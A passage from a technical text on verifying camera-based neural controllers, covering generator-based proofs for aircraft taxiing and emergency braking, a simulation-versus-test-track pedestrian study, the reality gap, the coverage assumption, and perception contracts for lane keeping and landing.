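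Katz and colleagues trained the generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs it with a second network, the discriminator. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the training data or from the generator. Training makes the discriminator better at telling the two apart and the generator better at producing images that the discriminator misclassifies as training data. The proof does not involve the discriminator.

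The generator's output has the same form as the controller's input, so Katz and colleagues joined the two into a single network:

$$(p, \theta, z_1, z_2)\ \longrightarrow\ \text{image}\ \longrightarrow\ (\hat p, \hat\theta).$$

The joined network has only four inputs. Ordinary inequalities can describe the starting states and the runway's edges, as with ACAS Xu, but here the proof also covers the step from image to estimate.

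### Cells, steering bounds and reachable states

Katz and colleagues considered positions from −11 to 11 metres and heading errors from −30 to 30 degrees. They divided each range into 128 equal parts, which gives 16,384 rectangular cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.

For each cell, a verification program finds the smallest and largest steering angles that can result from any position and heading in the cell and any permitted latent variables. It calculates bounds layer by layer, like the robustness verifiers described earlier, and splits the input ranges until the bounds are within 0.0001 of the true values. Splitting is practical because there are only four inputs.

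The next step is to work out where the aircraft can go. In each short time step $\Delta t$, its position and heading change according to

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi,$$

where $v$ is the speed of 5 metres per second and $L$ is the distance between the front and back wheels, also 5 metres. Suppose an aircraft is in a cell with positions from 2.00 to 2.17 metres and headings from 4.0 to 4.5 degrees, and the program has found that the steering angle lies between −4.0 and −2.5 degrees. If the controller holds its steering for one second, the heading falls to somewhere between 0 and 2 degrees. Meanwhile the aircraft drifts outwards by 17 to 28 centimetres, to between 2.17 and 2.45 metres.

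These ranges form a rectangle, and every cell that overlaps it counts as a possible successor. This example has at least 10 successors. The rectangle is larger than the real set of possible states, and the successor cells cover an even larger area. This makes the analysis pessimistic, but it includes every state that the aircraft could reach on generated images.

To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, the method marks every cell more than 10 metres from the centre as a failure. It then marks every cell that has a marked successor, and repeats this until there are no new cells to mark. The aircraft can't leave the runway from any cell that remains unmarked, however long it taxies. The latent variables may change arbitrarily between steps, so the proof also covers sequences of images that no real runway would produce.

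To show that the aircraft moves towards the centre, the method starts with a set of cells and repeatedly replaces the set with all the successors of its cells. If the set stops changing, it is invariant, meaning that an aircraft inside it stays inside.

### What the proof established

The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway from any starting position between the edges if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for starting states near an edge with the aircraft pointing away from the centre, where the paths it found off the runway might exist only because of the rounding to cells. But Katz and colleagues think the aircraft probably has too little time to turn in these states, so better verification wouldn't help with many of them.

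For the second property, the aircraft starts anywhere between the edges with a heading error of less than 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the set of reachable states has shrunk to a small invariant region near the centre line. The exact time is less certain than the result. For the same method, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives 22 seconds, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) gives 20. None of the papers explains the difference.

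The two results do not together guarantee that the aircraft reaches the centre from all these starting states without leaving the runway. Suppose an aircraft starts 9.9 metres from the centre, pointing 10 degrees outwards. Even with perfect estimates, the steering angle is only about −11.7 degrees, and by the equations above the aircraft drifts another 37 centimetres outwards, crossing the edge before it turns back. The second analysis allows this because its cells extend to 11 metres.

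Before attempting the proof, Katz and colleagues simulated taxiing from nine starting positions, using both simulator images and generated ones. The aircraft reached the centre every time, and its paths were similar with both kinds of image. The proof establishes that the aircraft reaches the centre from every starting state in the stated set, for every permitted sequence of generated images.

### From the runway to the generator

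The pessimistic rounding protects the proof from calculation errors but does not account for differences between the generated images and real camera images. These differences come from a series of substitutions.

| Original | Substitute | What the proof could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A camera on a real wing | X-Plane 11, a flight simulator | Anything the simulator draws wrongly or leaves out |
| The whole runway | A 200-metre stretch, starting about 300 metres along it | Different markings, surfaces and surroundings |
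| Colour images of 200 by 360 pixels | Cropped, brightness-adjusted greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels | Nothing, if the aircraft's software processes its images in the same way |
| 10,000 simulator images | A large generator trained on them | Variations that the generator didn't learn |
| The large generator | A smaller network that imitates it | Images that the smaller network doesn't reproduce |
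| Latent variables from −1 to 1 | Latent variables from −0.8 to 0.8 | Images that need more extreme values |

Katz and colleagues sampled a 200-metre stretch of runway, which the aircraft covers in 40 seconds at 5 metres per second. The claim that the aircraft stays near the centre indefinitely therefore assumes that the rest of the runway looks like that stretch. They left other weather conditions and times of day for future work.

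The smaller generator was necessary because most verification programs at the time could handle only simple layered networks. Katz and colleagues tried two ways of training it. When they trained it directly against the large generator's discriminator, it drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. This is a common failure in which a generator produces a narrow range of images that fool the discriminator. When they trained it mainly to copy the large generator's output, it drew both dashes and gaps, and they chose this version.

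The failed version shows that, with this approach, a worse generator can make the proof easier. If the generator leaves out the images on which the controller makes mistakes, the verifier has fewer cases to check and more cells pass. A generator that always drew the same easy image for each state would be equivalent to the detector that reports nothing.

The cut in the latent range needs justifying for the same reason. The initial verification results showed that the generator often produced images with unwanted artefacts when the latent variables were near the ends of their range. Excluding these images was reasonable because a camera wouldn't record them. But the cut removes 36 per cent of the square of possible latent values, and some of the excluded images may have been realistic. Katz and colleagues report that the cut did little harm to the generator's coverage, as measured by a metric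 they designed for this purpose.

### The recall metric

The metric estimates how much of the training data the generator can reproduce. For each training image $o_i$, taken at position $p_i$ and heading $\theta_i$, a verification program searches for the latent variables that produce the most similar image:

$$d_i = \min_{z}\ \|G(p_i, \theta_i, z) - o_i\|_2.$$

Here $G$ is the generator, and the distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, although the difference is usually spread over the whole image. Recall is the share of training images for which $d_i$ is below a chosen threshold. As expected, recall was higher for the generator that had copied the large one than for the version that drew only gaps. The better generator's worst match was an image near the limit of the state space, in which the runway's edge line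 was at a slightly wrong angle.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) later measured the same generator differently, setting both latent variables to zero and comparing its output with 1,002 simulator images. The typical error was 0.041 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or a Euclidean distance of about 0.46 over 128 pixels. The generator's best match for each image should be closer, since the latent variables can take values other than zero.

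Recall is useful for comparing generators, and it did expose the one that drew only gaps, but it is much weaker as support for the coverage assumption. The reference images are the generator's own training data, all taken from the same 200 metres of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. High recall therefore shows that the generator imitates X-Plane well on images it has already seen. Only a comparison with real images can show how well X-Plane imitates a real camera.

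The proof covers only exact outputs of the generator, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the generator is unlikely to reproduce any of the simulator's training images exactly. An image at a distance of 0.3 from the nearest output is therefore outside the proof, and the controller could in principle respond to it differently than to that output.

A stronger proof could close this gap by covering every image within a distance $r$ of some generated image. The share of training images it covered would then equal the recall with the limit set at $r$. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their generator with added noise in future work, which would be a step in this direction. But the noise would add as many as 128 inputs to the four that made the analysis practical. With a large $r$, the set would also include images that require a different answer, which is the problem Tramèr and colleagues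 demonstrated.

### Larger images

Cai and colleagues reduced two sources of pessimism in the analysis of the same taxiing network. The original method calculates the range of steering angles for a whole cell and then combines every angle with every position and heading in it, including combinations that can't occur. Cai and colleagues instead kept track of which steering angles go with which states. The original method also rounds to whole cells after each control step, so in some runs they analysed two steps at once before rounding.

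Starting from a single cell, the original method found 55 reachable cells after two steps, and the improved one found 25. The final region near the centre shrank from 661 cells to 240. This extra precision can decide whether a proof succeeds. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the original method could not. But analysing two steps at once took almost 4,000 hours of computing, compared with 51 for one step.

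Cai and colleagues also verified an emergency-braking system that uses larger images. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and a network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image in greyscale or colour. The colour images have 3,072 values, 24 times as many as the taxiing images. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and tried to prove for each cell that the car stops in time.

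Analysing one step at a time could not prove the greyscale system safe from any cell, even with the car almost stationary and nearly 60 metres from the obstacle. The controller acts 20 times per second, so a car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres between two actions, but the cells are 60 centimetres long. If the car can cross the boundary of its cell, the method counts the whole neighbouring cell as reachable. After 100 such steps, or 5 seconds, it counts an obstacle 60 metres away as reachable, although the car could have travelled at most 1.5 metres. Analysing three steps at once reduced this error enough to prove 2,669 cells safe, but left 3,868 undecided.

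Akinwande and colleagues settled all the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Part of their method works backwards from a collision. It calculates which states the car can reach by some intermediate time, then shows that no collision is possible from those states in the remaining time. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of them on the previously undecided cells.

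| Braking system | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, 20 actions per second (Cai and colleagues) | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| Colour, 10 actions per second (Cai and colleagues) | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Greyscale, 20 actions per second (Akinwande and colleagues) | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Colour, 20 actions per second, new generator (Akinwande and colleagues) | 47% | 35% | 18% |

A cell counts as unsafe if simulation found a collision from at least one state in it. Most of these collisions are weak evidence about the network, because the car starts too close to stop. Even with the strongest braking in the model, about 7.9 m/s², a collision is unavoidable from nearly a third of the states in the grid.

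The completed greyscale proof is an advance in verification, but its input model, the braking generator, is poor. Akinwande and colleagues compared the generator's output with images from CARLA, the driving simulator they used, on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical. It scored 0.449, while the small taxiing generator scored 0.849 on its own images. They observe that the braking generator reproduces the scene's average brightness but loses its structure. Cai and colleagues didn't publish their training data, so the generator may have been trained on different images from those used in this test.

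The proof also covers very little of the variation that the generator was designed to produce. Cai and colleagues list the generator's four latent variables as drawn from a standard normal distribution, but in the proof they restrict each one to between −0.01 and 0.01. A standard normal variable falls in this range about 0.8 per cent of the time, and four independent ones all do so about four times in a billion.

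Akinwande and colleagues address both weaknesses with a new generator for the colour images. They call it a world model, but it only draws images; separate equations describe how the car moves. It takes the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, instead of abstract latent variables. A reader can understand and criticize this range, and the specification comes closer to the original idea of a scene description whose entries have ordinary meanings. The new generator has fewer than 30,000 parameters but scored 0.823 for similarity, compared with 0.489 for the generator it replaced.

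However, its 13,056 images all come from one simulated town, and the sun's height is the only condition that varies at a given distance. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. They also don't claim that their proofs hold despite rounding errors in the software that calculates the bounds.

### What limits scale

These images are still tiny. The original pictures for the taxiing system had 216,000 colour values, 70 times as many as the largest images in these proofs. But the size and type of the networks matter more than the size of the images, because the method never divides up the space of images. The older generator for colour braking images has 3.9 million parameters, and when Akinwande and colleagues tried to verify the system with it, the problem didn't fit in the memory of an H100, a powerful graphics processor.

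More accurate perception can also be harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues gave each of three perception networks about 10 hours of computing on the same system. The most accurate network had an average distance error of 17 centimetres, and they could verify only 10 cells with it. With a much smaller network of a simpler type, they verified 120 cells, but its average error was 38 centimetres. They used the simpler network for the colour results in the table. A developer who needs a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

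Controllers usually work better when they act more often, but they also become harder to verify, because every action adds another round of approximation. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues could verify 90 per cent of the taxiing system's states when the controller acted once per second, 76 per cent at 10 times per second and none at 100 times. They then analysed a controller that acts continuously, replacing the network in each cell with a simple linear formula plus a margin of error. With this method they could verify 84 per cent of the states.

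That figure depends on the network's output staying within the margin everywhere in the cell. Verification programs couldn't determine whether it did for about 80 per cent of the cells, even when ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues gave one program up to 12 hours. In a few of the remaining cells, the output exceeded the margin by about 5 per cent. The researchers widened the margin by 10 per cent, which reduced the verifiable share to 83 per cent, but most cells remained unchecked. These questions later became a problem set in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, and were still in use in 2026.

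The number of state variables may be the hardest limit. Both systems have only two, which makes 16,384 cells with 128 divisions each. A street scene with one pedestrian needs at least five: two for the person's position, two for their velocity, and one for the car's speed. With the same divisions, that makes about 34 billion cells, before adding a second pedestrian or a parked van. Some researchers avoid generated images by bounding the perception error directly, but they still have to account for how the car and the people move.

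The generator would also need a way to describe people. Two numbers are enough to give an aircraft's position relative to a runway's fixed markings, but for pedestrians the scene description or the latent variables would have to cover posture, clothing, wheelchairs and bicycles. Any kind of person missing from the training images, as the construction worker was from SMIRK's training data, could also be missing from the proof.

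## Simulated pedestrian scenarios repeated on a test track

Engineers can check whether simulated results carry over to a real car by running the same scenario in simulation and on a test track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes such a comparison, using a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a self-driving car. The work involved testing rather than proof, but a proof inside a simulator also depends on how well the simulation matches the road.

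### A scenario written as a program

Scenic is a programming language for describing probabilistic scenes. A program fixes some features and gives others a range, and each run of the program draws one concrete case. In this experiment, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 metre per second, stops partway and then walks on. The program varies the pedestrian's start time (7 to 15 seconds after the car's), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds).

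The safety requirement is that the centre of the car always stays more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian:

$$\Box\,(\text{dist} > 2.5\ \text{m}).$$

The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so the rule leaves at most 40 centimetres in front of the bumper. Like the taxiing requirement, the rule applies to the whole system and refers only to positions, which the simulator records exactly.

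The car ran a January 2019 version of Baidu's Apollo software, which detects obstacles with lidar. The team scanned part of a test facility in Concord, California, and built a detailed virtual copy of it for the simulation. They simulated 1,294 cases drawn from the Scenic program, and 2 per cent violated the requirement. The unsafe cases didn't follow a simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.

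Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases to repeat with the real car: two that were unsafe in simulation (F), three that were safe but close to unsafe cases (M), and two that were safe by a wide margin (S). A dummy on a motorized platform played the pedestrian. Setting up the equipment took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so they completed 23 runs.

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distance on the track, range over runs (m) | Unsafe track runs |
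|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5 per cent), and the car hit the dummy in one of those five. The cases that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3 per cent). If simulation and track results were unrelated, a split this uneven would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, treating the runs as independent. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing track tests.

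The percentages are very uncertain because there were so few runs, and those runs repeat only seven cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 24 to 91 per cent for the first percentage and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the second.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) defines a false alarm as a simulated failure that doesn't occur in reality, and false confidence as a real failure that the simulator hides. False confidence is more dangerous because it can kill someone, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time. The one clear instance of false confidence is M3, where the car stayed 5.85 metres away in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. S1, which was supposed to be safe by a wide margin, came within 30 centimetres of violating the requirement.

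### Why the track runs differed

Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons for the differences. The car may have started in a slightly different place because of GPS error. Someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings. The experiment didn't measure how much each contributed.

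They could, however, remove some of the timing error. For four track runs, they worked out from the recordings what the dummy had done, and simulated that five times. They compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod metric, which takes the worst deviation in space or time. A single point that is 1 metre off and a constant delay of 1 second both count as a distance of 1. The real and simulated trajectories were 5 to 11 apart, whereas repeats of the same simulation were 1 to 4 apart. The simulated car also turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

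With a proven limit on this distance, engineers could transfer a guarantee from simulation to the road by requiring a larger margin in simulation. In M3, the car came 3.9 metres closer to the pedestrian on the track than in simulation. To allow for an error that large, the simulated distance would have to stay above 6.4 metres, which it does in none of the seven cases. The hand-started dummy may have caused some of the error, so better equipment might allow a smaller margin. But Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

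They also replayed Apollo's records of the six unsafe track runs to look for causes, which they present as hypotheses. In four runs, the planning software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In one, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the run that ended in a collision involved a perception failure, in which Apollo didn't detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

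The two unsafe runs of F1 had different causes, and so did the three unsafe runs of F2. A simulated failure can therefore recur on the track for a different reason, so the experiment is weak evidence that the simulator reproduces perception errors. It provides no evidence about camera images because Apollo used lidar.

Developers can avoid some of the expense of a track by using recordings they already have. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) describes a program that searches labelled recordings for moments that match a Scenic scenario. If a detector failed in the simulated scenario, developers can check whether it also fails on the matching real sensor data. The search relies on annotators having labelled the pedestrians correctly, and it can't find scenarios that nobody has recorded.

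### Newer measurements with cameras and generated video

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared simulation with reality using a small model car on indoor tracks. One driving system used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them. The study also tested mixed reality, which inserts simulated obstacles into the real car's sensor data while it drives. It counted the runs that ended in a crash or with the car off the track.

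| System and situation | Real | Simulated | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, same obstacles, true positions supplied | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Not tested |

The camera system produced false alarms in one situation and false confidence in another, so the simulator's results could not be corrected by assuming they were always too optimistic or always too pessimistic. In the lidar tests, the real car completed every run when the planner received the true positions of the obstacles, so its earlier failures came from perception. The simulation had hidden those failures because its sensor data was too clean.

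Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests wherever the researchers compared them. This is encouraging, although the samples are tiny and the obstacles didn't move. Pedestrians would be a harder test of the method, because the inserted figure is the part of the image whose realism is in doubt.

Some developers now use neural networks to generate driving video, which can look more realistic than conventional simulation. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested six of these generators in *WorldLens*, using perception networks trained on real footage. An object detector scored between 22 and 33 out of 100 on the generated video, compared with a reference score of 45, presumably from real video. A classifier's average confidence that the generated pedestrians were pedestrians ranged from 49 to 77 per cent, against a reference of 97 per cent. The generator that did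 best on this measure came fourth in object detection, so a good result on one measure of realism doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

Generators can also restyle a simulator's images to look more like photographs. According to *NeuralSRender* (2026), a detector trained on images from the simulator CARLA scored 35.1 in average precision on real photographs, and one trained on restyled versions scored 40.6. The score fell to 30.9 when only the distances in the scene guided the restyling. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt scenes from real recordings and reports that the resulting images were closer to the original camera footage than CARLA's were.

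Restyling creates a new problem for a specification because a restyled image keeps the simulator's labels, which are right only if the generator still draws each person in the same place. *DriveCtrl* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its restyled video as only approximately aligned with the original. It also notes that the usual scores for comparing real and generated video don't measure whether a scene makes sense as traffic.

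Generated video should also contain the right range of events. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 generators the beginnings of 200 real driving recordings, had each generator continue every recording 16 times, and measured quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. If a generator's continuations follow the same probabilities as reality, the real value is equally likely to take any of the 17 places when it is ranked with the 16 generated values, so it should be the smallest or largest in 2 out of 17 cases, or 11.8 per cent. It fell outside the range of the generated values in 28 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the generator. In one recording, the car ahead braked, but it didn't brake in any of the 16 continuations.

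This is a failure to cover how things move, which is separate from how they look. Liu and colleagues measured vehicles, not pedestrians, who may well be harder to predict. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues surveyed, only 12 dealt with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Most studies measured only one kind of outcome, such as image quality or driving behaviour, which makes it hard to tell which visual differences change the result of a test.

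*DriveE2E* (2025) notes that perception networks also perform worse when they move between real datasets recorded with different vehicles and sensors. Developers who replaced a camera would therefore have to check their input model again, even if it had matched the old camera perfectly.

### The objection that the gap has only moved

Better generators may fix many of these errors, but there is a more basic objection to proofs that rely on an input model. Write $G(s)$ for the images that the model generates for a scene $s$, and $R(s)$ for the images that a real camera could record of it. The proof covers every image in $G(s)$. To get a result about the road, one also needs the coverage assumption, which in its simplest form is

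$$R(s) \subseteq G(s) \quad \text{for every scene } s \in S.$$

Suppose $s$ includes a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Then $R(s)$ is the set of all real images with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and this description uses the concept that nobody could define over pixels. The input model removed the concept from the property to be proved, but the assumption now depends on it. A verifier can't check the assumption because $R(s)$ has no formal description.

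*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) makes a more general argument about software written by AI agents. A proof shows that a program meets its requirements in a model of its environment, but not that the model includes everything relevant in the real world. The same is true of a proof that uses a more detailed model. SMIRK's developers, for example, could add more construction workers, wheelchair users and people carrying ladders to their simulator. Each addition would help, but none would show that the simulator included every relevant kind of pedestrian.

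Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for problems with clear boundaries. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a model can include them all. Even then, the proof covers the arithmetic but not other problems, such as overheating. The small black-and-white grids of Girard-Satabin and colleagues also have clear boundaries, unlike streets.

The objection is correct, but moving the problem makes it somewhat easier, because "pedestrian" in the coverage assumption refers to people in the world, not to brightness values. Someone who stages a scene can check whether the input model generates a similar enough image, which is what the recall metric measures for the taxiing generator. The assumption can therefore be tested on a sample, even though it can't be proved for all images.

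### How much a sample of covered images supports

Suppose developers take 3,000 independent real images and find that the input model covers every one. By the $3/n$ rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that the uncovered share, $u$, is below 0.1 per cent. If they have also proved that the detector never fails on a covered image, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \underbrace{\Pr(\text{failure and covered})}_{0} + \Pr(\text{failure and uncovered}) \le u.$$

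The real failure rate is therefore also below 0.1 per cent. But the developers could have run the detector on the same 3,000 images instead. If it had made no mistakes, the $3/n$ rule would have given them the same bound without an input model or a proof.

In practice, the direct test would probably give a better bound, because a detector can easily be right about an image that the input model doesn't cover. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 images are uncovered and the detector handles all of them correctly. The coverage check then supports a failure rate of at most about 2.5 per cent, while the direct test still supports 0.1 per cent. The comparison also favours the proof by assuming that developers can tell for certain whether an image is covered.

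The proof would have a clear advantage if coverage were much easier to check than detection. A computer could compare millions of unlabelled camera images with the input model's output, and 3 million covered images would reduce the bound to one in a million. But without labels, the computer can check only whether each image resembles some generated image, not whether both show the same scene. A photograph of a dark street with a barely visible pedestrian may be very close to a generated image of an empty one. The check would count the photograph as covered, although the proof requires the detector to report nobody. Preventing this requires a distance measure that reliably separates images with different meanings, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that such a measure is as hard to find as a perfect classifier.

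### What the proof still adds

One coverage check can be used for many detectors, because coverage depends on the input model and the camera but not on the detector. Direct tests can also reuse images, but the bounds get looser as more detectors are tested. If developers test 20 detectors on the same 3,000 images and want to be 95 per cent confident that all 20 bounds hold at once, the standard correction allows each bound only a 0.25 per cent chance of being wrong. This raises the bound for a detector with no failures from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. With the coverage check, the bound stays at 0.1 per cent for every detector that has its own proof.

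That is a modest gain, but developers usually look at a detector's mistakes, change it and test it again, rather than just testing 20 finished detectors. After a few rounds, the detector may do well on those 3,000 images because the developers have adapted it to them, so the direct test no longer supports the bound. The coverage bound remains valid as long as nobody has adapted the input model to the same images.

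A proof also covers rare combinations of conditions. Suppose a detector fails only when the sun is low, the pedestrian wears dark clothes and a parked car hides their legs. If each condition holds independently in 1 image in 100, all three hold in 1 in a million. A sample of 3,000 real images has a 0.3 per cent chance of including such a case, and the 1,294 simulations by Fremont and colleagues probably wouldn't have included one either. A proof covers it if the input model includes all three conditions. The combination matters even though it is rare overall, because it might occur every winter afternoon at a particular crossing.

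However, a coverage check on 3,000 images would probably not include this combination either. Developers would know that the detector handles the generated version, but not whether it looks like the real one. The bound on the uncovered share, like the bound on a miss rate, applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample.

An input model makes its assumptions explicit enough to criticize. Readers of the braking study by Cai and colleagues can see that the proof restricts the generator's latent variables to a tiny range, and can object to it. A test set makes similar assumptions about which pedestrians matter, but they are harder to find because nobody had to write them down. Krentsel and colleagues accept that formalizing a model can expose its assumptions and narrow the gap, even if it can't close it.

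They also recommend monitoring important assumptions after deployment. A car could compare each camera image with the nearest image its input model can generate, and slow down if the difference is too large. Such a monitor would slow the car needlessly whenever it rejected an image that the detector would have handled correctly, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did with the construction worker.

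## Perception contracts: bounding the error a controller can tolerate

A proof needs an input model only because it has to work out what the perception software would output for each image. It can leave the images out if it assumes a limit on the output's error. Engineers can then calculate how large an error the controller can tolerate, and test separately whether the perception component stays within that limit.

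This approach develops the advice of Seshia and colleagues to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle. A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 43 metres to stop. If it must stop at least 5 metres short of an obstacle, it must start braking at least 48 metres away. If the software brakes when the estimated distance falls to 60 metres, the estimate may be up to 12 metres too long. This limit is a requirement on perception, and it follows from the speed, the brakes and the required gap. Seshia and colleagues suggest that an inexact requirement on the component, a "likely specification" inferred from how the system behaves, is good enough for testing it.

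### The two conditions

A perception contract sets such a limit for every state of the system. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a map $M$ that gives, for each true state $x$, the set $M(x)$ of outputs that the perception component may produce. Let $h(x,e)$ be its actual output in state $x$ and environment $e$, where $e$ lists conditions such as the brightness of the light. The contract must satisfy two conditions:

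- Conformance: $h(x,e) \in M(x)$ for every state and environment in the stated ranges.
- Correctness: the system stays safe even if the controller receives an arbitrary output from $M(x)$ at every step.

If correctness and conformance both hold, and the stated range of states includes every state the system can reach, the real system is safe. Correctness involves only the controller and the equations of motion, so ordinary verification methods can prove it without images. Engineers can test conformance without the controller by comparing the component's output with the true state.

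It is hard to satisfy both conditions with the same sets. The component conforms easily to a very large $M(x)$, but some of the permitted outputs may cause a crash. A very small $M(x)$ makes the system easy to prove safe, but the component's real outputs often fall outside it.

### A lane-keeping example

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, applied an early version of this idea to a simulated electric car. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in the camera image, and further software uses them to estimate the car's offset from the lane centre, $y$, and its heading relative to the lane, $\theta$. The car is unsafe if it is more than 2 metres from the centre. With offset and heading both positive to the left, the steering angle is

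$$\delta = -\hat\theta - \arctan\!\left(\frac{K\hat y}{v}\right),$$

where the hats mark estimates, $v$ is the speed, and $K$ sets how strongly the car corrects its offset. The first term straightens the car and the second turns it towards the centre. After a short time $\Delta t$, the new offset is

$$y' = y + v\,\Delta t\,\sin(\theta+\delta).$$

To see how much error is tolerable, suppose the heading estimate is exact and the wheels stay within their steering limit. The true and estimated headings then cancel, and for small angles $y' \approx y - K\,\Delta t\,\hat y$. With the illustrative values $K = 1$ per second and $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds, this becomes $y' \approx y - 0.1\,\hat y$.

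A simple safety requirement is that the offset must never grow. The car moves outwards only if the estimate puts it on the wrong side of the centre. The estimate can therefore be up to 1 metre too far to the right when the car is 1 metre to the left, but only 10 centimetres too far when the car is 10 centimetres to the left. A contract that allows an error of up to $|y|$ guarantees that a car starting within 1.2 metres of the centre stays within 1.2 metres, well inside the 2-metre limit.

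No real component can meet this contract at the exact centre, where the tolerance is zero, although the car is safest there. The requirement is stricter than it has to be. Suppose instead that the estimate is always within 30 centimetres of the truth. For a car to the left of the centre, $\hat y \ge y - 0.3$, so

$$y' \le y - 0.1\,(y - 0.3) = 0.9\,y + 0.03.$$

A car 1.2 metres from the centre moves in to at most 1.11 metres. A car at 10 centimetres may drift out to 12, but a car within 30 centimetres stays within 30. A constant tolerance of 30 centimetres is therefore enough to prove that the car stays within 1.2 metres and ends up within about 30 centimetres of the centre.

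Hsieh and colleagues also allowed for heading errors. They divided offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees into rectangular cells. For each cell, they used at least 300 simulated images to fit a formula that predicts LaneNet's typical estimate. They then used a solver to find how far an estimate could be from the prediction without increasing a combined measure of offset and heading error. They checked the resulting contract against the controller's code with a verification program.

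Finally, Hsieh and colleagues measured the share of LaneNet's estimates that fell within the permitted distance. With the finest division into cells, this share exceeded 90 per cent in several cells, but it was low in a band of cells that included the lane centre, because their requirement also forbids any increase in error. They argue that this matters little because a car at the centre is where it should be. However, the step-by-step proof needs the estimate to be within the permitted distance in every state the car passes through, and a car that works well spends most of its time near the centre. A requirement like the 30-centimetre version would fit the purpose better. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the share as the probability that the car is safe, since the test images may not reflect how often each situation occurs on the road.

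### An automated landing

Hsieh and colleagues started from the largest safe error and measured how often LaneNet stayed within it. Li and colleagues instead measured the errors and searched for conditions in which the system is safe despite them. They studied a system that lands an aircraft using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The descent starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown, and the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. The environment has two variables, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun relative to the runway.

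To build the contract, the method samples states and lighting conditions and runs the real perception code on simulated images. It fits one formula for the typical estimate in each state and another for a radius around it that covers a chosen share of the samples. Li and colleagues wanted 99.9 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of all estimates conform. They allowed a gap of 1 percentage point between the sample and the truth, which requires

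$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.001}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 34{,}500$$

samples. They used 40,000. Strictly, this formula applies to a contract fixed before the sampling, whereas their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, though with so many samples the difference is probably small.

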